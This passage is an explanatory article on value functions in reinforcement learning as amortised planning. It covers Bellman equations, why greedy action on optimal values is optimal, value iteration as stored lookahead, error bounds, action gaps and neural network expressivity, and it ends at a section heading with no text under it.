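# Value functions as amortised planning in reinforcement learning policies

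## What are value functions, and what does it mean to amortise planning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. An agent might play backgammon, balance a pole or drive the joints of a robot. Most methods rely on a value function, which takes a situation and returns the long-run reward an agent can expect from there.

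If the values are right, the agent can choose well without looking ahead when it acts. It takes the action with the best value, which already includes the long-term consequences. A value function can amortise planning in the sense that the agent does the work of foresight once, during training, and every later decision needs little computation. Whether the stored result still counts as planning depends on which definition of planning one adopts.

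### The vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the basic terms. At each time step, the agent has a *state* $s$, which is the information it has about its environment, and takes an *action* $a$. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and a natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A policy can be a lookup table or a program that searches for a minute before each move.

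What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps from now counts about 39% as much ($0.9^9$) as the same reward on the next step. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

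The value of a state under a policy is the return one should expect, on average, from starting there and following that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

A second kind of value fixes the first action as well. The agent takes $a$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

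The superscript matters because the value of a state depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid, one cell at a time, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any action in a special cell A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom of the grid, four cells below. (Another cell, B, works the same way but gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent down two cells.) For an agent that moves at random, the value of A is 8.8, which is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent lands next to the edge and tends to bump into it. For an agent that behaves as well as possible, the value of A is 24.4. This agent walks straight back up and collects another 10 every fifth step, for a total of $10/(1-0.9^5)$. The values under the best possible behaviour are called the *optimal* value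 functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest value according to the agent's value function. With a $Q$ function, the agent finds it by comparing the values of the available actions. With only a $V$ function, the agent must look one step ahead, which requires a *model*, meaning anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Sutton and Barto describe $Q$ as, in effect, a cache of the results of all these one-step searches. *Model-free* methods learn from experience alone, without an explicit model of the environment. Greedy actions under $V^*$ or $Q^*$ are optimal in the long run because of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values one step later.

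An agent can plan when it needs to act, by working out the consequences of its options from its current state. Alternatively, the computation can run beforehand, over many states, and produce a policy or value function that the agent only has to consult when it acts.

A tic-tac-toe player from the same textbook shows what the second arrangement can achieve. The player keeps a table with its current estimate of the chance of winning from each board position. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones get 0, and the rest start at 0.5. Most of the time, the player picks the move that leads to the highest number. After each such move, it shifts the number for the earlier position slightly towards the number for the later one. This type of update, which sets a state's value from what comes one step later, is called a *backup*. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads to earlier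 positions in the table. Against a shortsighted opponent, the player learns to set traps several moves long, although it never examines more than its own next move and has no model of the opponent.

### Paying once

To amortise a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the technical use of the word to variational inference, a family of statistical methods that approximate a probability distribution by solving an optimisation problem. Researchers had to solve a nearly identical problem for every data point, and found they could train a network to predict the solutions. Reinforcement learning researchers had independently developed the same technique without calling it amortisation.

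Take an agent that already has a $Q$ function and wants the best action in one particular state. The problem it faces is

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \, Q(s,a)$$

If there are four possible actions, the agent compares four numbers. If an action is a list of seventeen motor torques, each of which can take any value in a range, it needs a numerical search, and it needs a new one in the next state. Amortisation replaces this series of searches with a single, larger problem:

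$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\,Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is a learned policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $p(s)$ is a distribution over the states the agent is likely to meet. The search is now over $\theta$ instead of actions, and it happens once. After that, choosing an action in any new state takes one evaluation of $\pi_\theta$.

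The two problems need not give the same answer. The second optimises the average quality of actions over $p(s)$, using one set of parameters for every state. If the function is flexible enough to output the best action in every state that $p(s)$ covers, no quality is lost in those states. Otherwise, the policy accepts worse actions in some states to get better ones in others. The objective places no requirement on actions in states outside $p(s)$. The shortfall in action quality is called the amortisation gap.

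Amortisation sometimes means learning from solved examples. A researcher with a slow but reliable planner can run it on many states, then train the policy to reproduce the planner's actions by minimising the squared difference. Amos counts this kind of imitation as amortisation by regression. But the objective above contains no solved examples. Training can shift the policy's output at each state in whichever direction raises $Q$, without ever computing a best action.

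### How much faster?

Amos timed the difference on a simulated humanoid robot, a common test problem in which the state consists of 45 numbers (such as joint angles and velocities) and the action of 17 torques. The policy and the $Q$ function had already been trained in earlier work. Amos took 1,000 states from an expert's trajectory and looked for the best action in each, first by optimising the torques from scratch with Adam, a widely used gradient method, and then by evaluating the policy. The policy took 0.65 milliseconds for all 1,000 states on a single graphics card, about 1,000 times faster than Adam.

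Neither method looks ahead, because both take $Q$ as given and $Q$ already accounts for future rewards. The factor of 1,000 therefore measures only the computation saved by using the policy instead of searching over present actions. It excludes the computation saved by the value function, which lets the agent act without working through future states.

A further test in the tutorial comes closer to planning, because the optimiser searched over sequences of three actions, using a model to predict the states in between. The amortised version took 5.8 milliseconds and was about 700 times faster. This ratio, too, depends on the optimiser chosen for comparison. Amos calls Adam a reasonable baseline for such a short horizon, but notes that standard control methods are often ideal for solving these problems from scratch, so a specialised planner might well reduce the difference. The comparison also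 scores actions by the learned estimates, not by the robot's actual performance. Since $Q$ is itself a neural network, optimising hard against it can find actions that score well but work badly. Amos sets this problem aside to keep the timing comparison simple.

Neither ratio includes training time. If training the policy takes time $C$, a fresh optimisation takes $c$ per state and the policy takes $c'$ per state, then amortisation saves time overall only after $C/(c-c')$ states. At the batched speeds of the first test, it would take about 5.5 million states to make up for an hour of training. That is worthwhile for a robot that must act many times a second and may have no time to optimise on the spot, but not for a problem that comes up only twice. Amos acknowledges that learning the amortised function often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have, and that its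 answers typically cannot match the accuracy of a standard solver. The method works best when the inputs come from a narrow range. Reinforcement learning suits it because a policy only has to cover the states that occur in one environment, rather than every possible control problem.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The contrast between the two objectives also applies to whole systems. *Direct* optimisation works out an answer for the case at hand. For example, a chess program might build a tree of possible continuations for a single decision, then play the most promising move. *Amortised* optimisation uses its computation to fit a function from cases to answers, and afterwards only has to evaluate that function.

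Given more computing time, the chess program can search deeper, and its moves will usually improve if its model of the game is correct. A fitted function does not improve with more time, because evaluating it again yields the same output. Its performance in unfamiliar cases depends on its training data and on how well it generalises from them. Training data are less of a limit in reinforcement learning than elsewhere, because an agent generates its own data and can generate more with extra computing power during training.

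Direct and amortised optimisers also differ in when they use the reward. A direct optimiser evaluates its objective every time it acts, while an amortised one uses the reward only for updates during training. Amos defines a *fully amortised* model as one that maps the input to a solution without any access to the objective. In a new situation, such a policy extends the habits that earned reward before, without checking whether they would earn reward now.

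Model-free reinforcement learning counts as amortised. Q-learning learns a $Q$ function from experience, and policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly towards higher return. Both use reward to fit a function and then run that function. Model-based methods are direct only if they use their model while acting. PILCO, an early system for robot control, is both model-based and amortised, because it fits a model to data and then trains a policy on the model's predictions. Q-learning is not entirely amortised, since an agent with a few actions still compares their values at run time, but this comparison is trivial and all the information about the future is in the stored values.

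Most working systems that search when choosing an action also use a learned value function or policy. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, learned its value function by playing against itself. When choosing a move, it searched a few steps ahead and used the learned values to score the positions where the search stopped. Sutton and Barto report that deeper search gave better moves but took longer. Other systems use a learned policy to suggest an initial sequence of actions, which a planner then improves. Learning reduces the amount of search needed, and searching also corrects some of the errors in the learned value function or policy.

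The label "amortised" describes how the policy came about and what it has access to when it runs, but not how the fitted function computes its outputs. If a small search were the best way to produce the right outputs, training could in principle yield a network that performs one internally, within a single evaluation. Only examining the network itself can show whether it does.

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, and its *weights* are the numbers on the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights; in a *frozen* policy they no longer change. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output, and the *activations* are the numbers the units produce during that run, which differ from input to input. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read specific information from the activations, such as which square a chess piece will move to two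 turns later. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher performs an *intervention*, deliberately changing the activations or weights and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

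## Why can acting greedily be optimal without looking ahead?

A greedy agent compares its options one step ahead, without looking further. Sutton and Barto note that computer scientists call any procedure greedy if it chooses based on local considerations and may therefore lose access to better options later. A greedy agent avoids this problem only if the values it compares already include the later consequences.

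An agent can move left or right in each of three states, A, B and C, arranged in a row. Moving left from A gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, moving right from C gives a reward of 10 and ends it, and all other moves give 0. The discount factor is 0.9. At A, an agent that maximises immediate reward moves left and gets 2. Moving right three times instead earns the reward of 10, which has a discounted value of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ at A, so moving right is optimal.

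### The Bellman equation

Richard Bellman developed the theory of such problems in the 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) objected to the obvious method of listing every possible sequence of decisions, working out the return from each and picking the best. He argued that the list soon becomes unmanageable and contains more information than anyone needs, because someone who knows what to do now, whatever the current state, doesn't need to know the later decisions in advance.

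Bellman's *principle of optimality* states that, whatever the first state and first decision, an optimal policy's remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. If they were not, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole policy. Bellman (1957) gave the theory a book-length treatment in *Dynamic Programming*. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) wrote the principle as a recurrence for processes with a reward at every stage. The best expected return over $N$ stages is the maximum, over all possible first decisions, of the immediate reward plus the best expected return over the remaining $N-1$ stages.

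Reinforcement learning usually drops the fixed number of stages and adds a discount factor. The result is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\big]$$

The version for state–action pairs has the maximum on the inside, because the first action is already fixed:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1},a') \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\big]$$

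For the three states, the first equation becomes three small ones:

$$V^*(A) = \max(2,\ 0.9\,V^*(B))$$
$$V^*(B) = \max(0.9\,V^*(A),\ 0.9\,V^*(C))$$
$$V^*(C) = \max(10,\ 0.9\,V^*(B))$$

The optimal state values are 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. $Q^*$ is 2 for left and 8.1 for right at A, 7.29 and 9 at B, and 8.1 and 10 at C.

The equation holds because no policy can beat the right-hand side and some policy reaches it. Any policy has to take some first action, and from the next state it can do no better than $V^*$. An agent reaches the right-hand side by taking the maximising action and behaving optimally from then on. This argument assumes that a single policy can be the best from every state at once. Flemming (2024) proves this for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, which supplies proofs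 that Sutton and Barto's textbook leaves out.

### Why the greedy policy is optimal

Let $g$ be a policy that is greedy on $V^*$, so that in every state it picks an action that reaches the maximum in the Bellman equation. For the actions of $g$, the equation holds without the maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\big]$$

This is true in every state, including the next one, so we can replace $V^*(S_{t+1})$ by the same expression one step later. After $n$ rounds of this,

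$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} \mid S_t = s\big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[V^*(S_{t+n}) \mid S_t = s\big]$$

The first term on the right is the reward $g$ earns in its first $n$ moves, and the second is the optimal value still available after them, discounted by $\gamma^n$. If rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the values are also bounded and $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the second term vanishes as $n$ grows. This leaves $V^*(s) = V^g(s)$ for every state $s$, so the greedy policy is optimal.

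In the example, a greedy agent at A compares 2 with $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and goes right. At B it goes right again, and at C it collects the 10. It never considers more than one move at a time, and its return from A is 8.1.

Conversely, every optimal policy is greedy on $V^*$. Flemming also shows that the optimality equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $d$ be the largest difference between two solutions in any state. The right-hand side of the equation multiplies differences between next-state values by $\gamma$, and taking the maximum cannot increase them. So $d$ is at most $\gamma d$, which means $d$ must be zero. Therefore, a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy on its own values, and an agent can confirm that its policy is optimal by checking single steps, without comparing whole courses of action.

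Sometimes a rule that uses only immediate quantities is optimal too. In one of Bellman's examples, the owner of two gold mines has a single machine. In either mine, the machine has some probability of extracting a fixed fraction of the remaining gold, and otherwise breaks for good. The best rule is to use it in the mine where the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss is larger. Unlike greedy choice on $V^*$, this rule is optimal only because of the structure of the particular problem. Bellman mentions a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro in which it fails for a more complicated process.

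### Sweeps as stored lookahead

An agent still has to obtain $V^*$. *Value iteration* starts from any values, such as all zeros, and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state, over and over. Sutton and Barto, in *Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture slides for their textbook, call one backup of every state a *sweep*. In the example, the sweeps run as follows:

| Sweeps done | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Left at A | Right at A | Greedy move at A |
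|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 8.1 | right |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 8.1 | right |

A fourth sweep changes nothing. The effect of the large reward at C spreads one state to the left with each sweep. After two sweeps, the greedy move at A is correct, although the stored value of A is still wrong.

Each sweep adds one move of lookahead. If all values start at zero, the first sweep sets each state's value to the best expected reward from a single move. The second sweep maximises the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted one-move value of the state that follows, which gives the best expected return from two moves. In the same way, $k$ sweeps give the best expected return from $k$ moves. Acting greedily on these values adds one more move of lookahead, so the agent takes the first action of the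 best plan for $k+1$ moves. If transitions are random, the plan can choose later actions based on the states the agent reaches.

We can check this at A with $k = 2$. An agent that looks three moves ahead compares five sequences of moves. It can leave immediately for 2, or go right, come back and then leave, which is worth $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$. Two other sequences move between the states and earn nothing within three moves. The fifth goes right three times and is worth 8.1, so the agent goes right. An agent that acts greedily after two sweeps also goes right.

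Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general statement. Write $T$ for one sweep and $\mathcal{G}_h(v)$ for the set of policies that look $h$ steps ahead and use the values $v$ to score the states where the lookahead stops. Then

$$\mathcal{G}_h(v) = \mathcal{G}_1(T^{h-1}v)$$

Looking $h$ steps ahead with the old values gives the same choices as looking one step ahead with values that have gone through $h-1$ sweeps. Training can therefore do in advance the lookahead that an agent would otherwise do when choosing an action. Once the values reach $V^*$, further sweeps do not change them, so deeper search cannot improve the agent's choices.

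The starting values can be rough estimates from earlier learning instead of zeros. Each sweep pushes them one step further into the future, where discounting gives them less weight. Each sweep also multiplies the largest error over all states by at most $\gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 sweeps are enough to cut that error to a tenth in any problem, while guaranteeing the same reduction when $\gamma = 0.99$ takes 230 sweeps. The example needs only three sweeps because its longest useful path has three moves.

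Sweeps and tree search make the same choices but require very different amounts of computation. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that with a known model, sweeps produce the $h$-step policy in time proportional to $h$. In a search tree, the number of sequences can grow exponentially with depth. With two moves per state, a search 20 moves deep may have to compare about a million sequences to make one decision. Nineteen sweeps over a thousand such states require 38,000 evaluations of a move, and the result covers every state.

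The comparison reverses when there are too many states to visit. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. A search from the current position can ignore nearly all of them. Efroni and colleagues describe the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as using approximate multi-step lookahead on top of learned values.

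Sweeps also require a model, and a model-free agent has none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that dynamic programming uses the known dynamics to update all states and actions together, while reinforcement learning updates only the state and action it has just sampled. Suppose the agent in the example walks from A through B to C and out, and backs up its $Q$ value after each move. On the first walk, it learns only that moving right from C is worth 10. On the second, it learns that moving right from B is worth 9, and on the third, that moving right from A is worth 8.1. The information travels backwards just as it does in the sweeps. If the agent instead stored one walk and made the updates in reverse order, a single pass would be enough, so the rule of one step per sweep applies only when each sweep computes all its new values from the old ones.

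Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, compared these routes on grid mazes. They proved that in a deterministic problem with a reachable goal and positive costs, a simplified form of Q-learning arrives at exactly $Q^*$ after finitely many updates, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. On one maze, they varied the share of moves the agent made to explore. Q-learning found the correct values for all states in every run at 90% and 100%, but not at 75% or below. At 50% or below, it never got every state right, although it found the optimal value of the starting state sooner. An alternative program explored the maze to draw a map, then ran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, on the map. It was about 250 times faster than Q-learning at 90% exploration. A learner without a map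 can end up with the same stored function as a planner with one, but it has to visit every state where the function is supposed to be right.

### Three degrees of storage

How much an agent must compute when it acts depends on what it has stored. With $V^*$, the agent in the example stores three numbers and needs a model to look one step ahead. At A, it must predict that left gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, and that right gives no reward and leads to B, before it can compare 2 with $0.9 \times 9$.

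With $Q^*$, the agent stores six numbers and needs no model. At A, it compares the stored values 2 and 8.1. Sutton and Barto describe a tradeoff in which the agent needs a larger table but doesn't have to know anything about the states that might follow.

A stored policy contains no values to compare. It has three entries, all "right", and the agent looks up the one for its current state. The entries don't include why right is better or by how much, so an agent that has only the policy cannot work out that a wrong move lowers the return by 6.1 at A and 1.71 at B.

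An agent can always derive $V^*$ and an optimal policy from $Q^*$ by taking the highest action value in each state as $V^*$ and choosing the action that has it. Deriving $Q^*$ from either of them requires a model of the environment. Bellman pointed out that an optimal policy determines the value function and that the value function determines all the optimal policies, but in his setting the dynamics are known. If they are unknown, someone who has only the policy would have to run it and observe the rewards.

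*Actor–critic* methods train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. Suppose the critic values A at 2 and B at 9, and the actor goes right from A to B. The reward is 0, but the discounted value of B is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, which is 6.1 more than the critic's estimate for A. Training therefore makes the actor more likely to go right from A. The critic has turned a consequence two moves away into an immediate training signal. The trained agent usually chooses its moves using only the actor, so deleting the critic would not change them. Training has already stored whatever foresight the critic supplied in the actor's weights.

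### What the argument requires

Acting greedily is guaranteed to be optimal only if the values are those of an optimal policy. For any policy $\pi$, the *policy improvement theorem* states that acting greedily on $V^\pi$ is at least as good as following $\pi$ from every state. The proof is the same chain of substitutions as before, with "at most" in place of "equals". But the improved policy may still not be optimal. Suppose the agent in the example always goes left, which gives values of 2 at A, 1.8 at B and 1.62 at C. Acting greedily on these values changes only the move at C, where going right gives 10 instead of 1.62. At B, left still looks better because the stored value of C is for a policy that turns back there.

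If the agent recomputes the values for its new policy and acts greedily again, it now goes right from B. A third round corrects its action in A, and a fourth changes nothing, so the policy is optimal by Flemming's result. This alternation is called *policy iteration*. Efroni and colleagues show that a longer lookahead in each round reduces the bound on the number of rounds, but each round takes more computation. With three steps of lookahead, the always-left agent would correct its actions in all three states in one round.

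The state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the future, a condition called the *Markov property*. Suppose moving right from C pays 10 if the agent has already visited A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts at B should go left first and right later, so no single direction is correct for B. A policy that always makes the same move in a given cell can earn at most 1.8 from B, by going left twice. If the state also records whether the agent has visited A, B becomes two states, each with its own value and best move. The greedy agent then visits A before collecting the 10, for a return of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

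The rewards and dynamics must also be the same as when the agent computed the values. If the reward at C fell from 10 to 1, an agent at A using the stored values would still go right.

Which action is optimal also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma$ below about 0.45, the reward of 10 at C is worth less than 2 to an agent at A, so the greedy agent correctly takes the 2.

### Ties and endless loops

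The proof also relied on the outstanding value shrinking to zero, which may not happen with a discount factor of 1. In the example, every state is then worth 10, because the agent can collect the large reward from anywhere and delay does not reduce the reward's value. Moving left from A still has a $Q^*$ of 2, but every other move in every state has a $Q^*$ of 10. A greedy agent may therefore alternate forever between moving left from C and right from B. Its values are all correct and each move has the highest value available, yet its return is zero. In the equation from the proof, the rewards add up to 0 after any number of moves, and the outstanding value stays at 10.

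Flemming uses nearly the same example, with three cells and a reward of 1 for reaching the last, to show that the policy improvement theorem needs a condition the textbook does not state explicitly. Without discounting, his version of the theorem requires both the old and new policies to reach a terminal state within some fixed number of steps.

Without discounting, the equation also no longer has a unique solution. A value of 50 in all three states satisfies it as well as 10 does, because each state has a neighbour worth 50 and moving there carries no penalty. Value iteration that started from these values would never correct them.

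Breaking ties at random works in this example because the agent will eventually go right from C. A small penalty for every move also works. With a penalty of 0.1, the states are worth 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9, and going right is strictly better everywhere. Discounting has the same effect here. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back from C is worth 8.1, while going right is worth 10.

But discounting can also create loops. Georgiev and colleagues describe a row of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. Each move from position $x$ carries a penalty of $x+1$, so the total penalty for walking from 0 to the goal is 15. An agent at 0 can also push against the wall forever, with a penalty of 1 per move. Without discounting, the total penalty for staying is infinite. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while the penalty for the walk is about 11.4. The greedy agent therefore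 stays at the wall, which is optimal for the discounted objective. At 0.95, the penalty is 20 for staying and about 13.1 for walking, so the agent goes to the goal.

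## What happens when the value function is only approximately right?

The guarantee for greedy choice assumes exact values, which a trained agent almost never has. It has learned from a limited number of moves, and if it uses a neural network, an update that improves the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Its values are therefore a little wrong nearly everywhere. The loss in return depends on the size of the errors and where they occur.

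### From errors in value to losses in return

Suppose every stored state value is within $e$ of the optimal one. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened a 1987 result by Bertsekas and showed that the greedy policy $g$ then satisfies

$$V^*(s) - V^g(s) \le \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The bound comes from adding up the most the agent can lose at each decision. The agent scores each action by its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the stored value of the next state, so each score is off by at most $\gamma e$. In the worst case, the score of a poor action is $\gamma e$ too high and the score of the best action is $\gamma e$ too low, so the agent can pick an action that is worse than the best one by up to $2\gamma e$. The agent may lose this much at every step, but a loss $t$ steps from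 now is discounted by $\gamma^t$, so the total loss is at most $2\gamma e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, state values lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.1% of that range can lower the agent's expected return by up to 19.8% of the range.

Losses of this size can occur. Imagine an agent that can either leave a room, after which nothing more happens, or stay for a penalty of 0.197 per step. Leaving at once is optimal, and the room and the outside both have an optimal value of 0. But suppose the agent values the room at 0.1 and the outside at −0.1. Staying scores $-0.197 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = -0.098$ and leaving scores −0.099, so the agent stays. The comparison is the same at every step, so it stays forever, for a total discounted penalty of 19.7.

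If an agent stores $Q$ values with errors of at most $e$, the bound is $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 with the same numbers. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, an online chapter adapted from Singh and Yee's work, gives a similar short proof.

Lookahead lowers the bound. By Efroni and colleagues' result, $H$ steps of lookahead amount to $H-1$ sweeps followed by a greedy choice. The sweeps shrink the largest error to at most $\gamma^{H-1}e$, so the bound becomes

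$$\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound falls slowly with deeper lookahead, from 19.6 for two steps to 18.1 for ten and 7.3 for a hundred, even if the agent's model is correct. But these are worst-case guarantees, and a little search may be enough in a particular problem. In the room, an agent that looks two steps ahead counts the penalty for staying twice. Its best plan that begins with staying scores −0.294, against −0.098 for leaving, so it leaves.

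### The action gap

The bound does not depend on how much the available actions differ in value. The *action gap* in a state is the difference in $Q^*$ between the best action and the second-best. If every $Q$ value in that state is wrong by less than half the gap, the agent still chooses the best action. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap at A is $8.1 - 2 = 6.1$, so errors below 3.05 do not change the agent's choice there. At B the gap is 1.71, so the limit is 0.855.

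Larger errors can change the choice. If an agent that uses state values scores B at 2 instead of 9, going right from A seems to be worth 1.8. The agent takes the 2 on the left and gets 6.1 less than it would have by going right. For an error of 7, the general bound allows a loss of up to 126, although no state in this problem is worth more than 10. A second step of lookahead corrects the mistake. The agent then calculates as far as C, which it correctly values at 10, and finds that going right is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. If it had scored C at 2 as well, it would have needed a third step to reach the reward.

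Gaps tend to be small where a mistake is easy to undo. With a discount factor of 0.99, turning back at B delays the reward by two moves, so the gap there is only 0.197. Suppose the agent's $Q$ value at B is 0.1 too low for right and 0.1 too high for left. The agent turns back to A, correctly goes right to B, then turns back again, and repeats this forever. Each wrong turn loses less than 0.2, but together they lose the whole 9.9 that B is worth. Errors of 3 at A would have made no difference. The average error of a value function therefore poorly predicts how well the agent will act.

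### Can a network hold the optimal values?

More training can reduce some errors. Others remain because the network is unable to represent the right function.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a problem with very simple dynamics but a very complicated optimal policy. The state is a number between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles it and keeps only the fractional part. Action 1 does the same but adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The reward is about 1 if the state is at least one half, and about 0 otherwise.

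When the state is written in binary, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit after the point. If we ignore carries, action 1 also flips the digit that lands in place $H$, which reaches the front $H-1$ moves later and determines the reward then. To bring as many ones as possible to the front, the agent should take action 1 whenever digit $H+1$ of the current state is 0.

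That rule takes one sentence to state, but the optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces because digit $H+1$ changes back and forth as the state increases from 0 to 1. The dynamics for each action have at most three pieces. The policy has 2,048 pieces at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The number of pieces matters because standard networks compute functions made of straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of $d$ units can produce at most $d+1$ of them. Dong and colleagues proved that any such function needs a number of pieces exponential in $H$ to reach even 92% of the optimal reward, whether it represents the policy directly or the $Q$ values from which the policy is derived. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs exponentially many units. Adding layers can avoid this, since the possible number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.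 Dong and colleagues tried a deep design that imitates repeated Bellman backups, but found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

Search also lets the agent behave optimally with a simpler value function. With $k$ steps of lookahead, $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces are enough. Each extra step halves the number of pieces the agent has to store and doubles the number of action sequences an exhaustive search has to compare.

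This problem was built to be difficult, so Dong and colleagues also generated problems at random, with dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. With a fully random method, 8.6% of 1,000 problems had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a method that favoured fluctuating dynamics, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

Dong and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on one random problem whose optimal policy had 765 pieces and whose optimal $Q$ function had about 40,000. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories, DQN did not find a near-optimal policy, but adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model brought it close. They attribute the failure to the limits of what the network can represent. By their count, however, a network of this width can have 16,385 pieces, which is too few for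 the exact $Q$ function but far more than a 765-piece policy requires. The network may therefore have been able to represent a good policy that training failed to find.

They did not find a realistic environment with this problem. On several simulated robot tasks, including one where a hand reorients a cube, a large enough network with enough training matched the best known performance. A planner sped up learning but gave no further benefit once training had converged. Values can also be simpler than the dynamics, when an environment contains complicated processes that never affect the reward.

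### When the architecture sets the limit

In some planning problems, researchers can predict which values a network will fail to learn. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) trained a graph neural network to predict the length of the shortest plan from a given state in puzzle-like tasks, such as moving blocks or delivering packages by truck. The network keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates it with messages from related objects. They trained it on small problems that a search program had solved and tested it on larger ones. At each step, the agent moved to the next state with the shortest predicted plan.

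The better of two designs solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them with a shortest plan. The shortest plans totalled 1,462 moves, so the greedy agent made hardly any mistakes.

All six of the longer plans came from the Rovers domain, where vehicles collect soil samples. Graph networks of this type can only compute properties that a logic with two variables can express, but in Rovers each vehicle has its own map, so whether a rover can drive from one place to another is a relation between three objects. To check this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues designed a simpler task in which robot vacuums have to clean a particular spot. When the robots had separate maps, the agent solved 1 of 20 problems optimally. It solved 4 optimally when the number of robots was limited to five, and all 20 when the robots had the same map.

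These results come from domains the researchers chose because their optimal values have a compact formula. In the full version of Blocksworld, where the agent must rearrange blocks into given towers, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a compact function that is always optimal is unlikely to exist. But a policy can be useful without being optimal. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained graph networks with actor–critic methods, and their policies solved all 49 Blocksworld test problems, some with 20 blocks. When one of these agents instead acted greedily on its critic's values, it failed to solve three Blocksworld problems, so its stored policy was more reliable than the values that helped train it.

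Across ten domains, the standard version solved 192 of 220 problems when it always took its most probable move. Ståhlberg and colleagues traced the main failures to the two-variable limit and to domains where no general policy can be optimal. They dealt with both by adding relations to the state description and changing the costs the agent minimised, without changing the learning algorithm.

### Networks with weights written by hand

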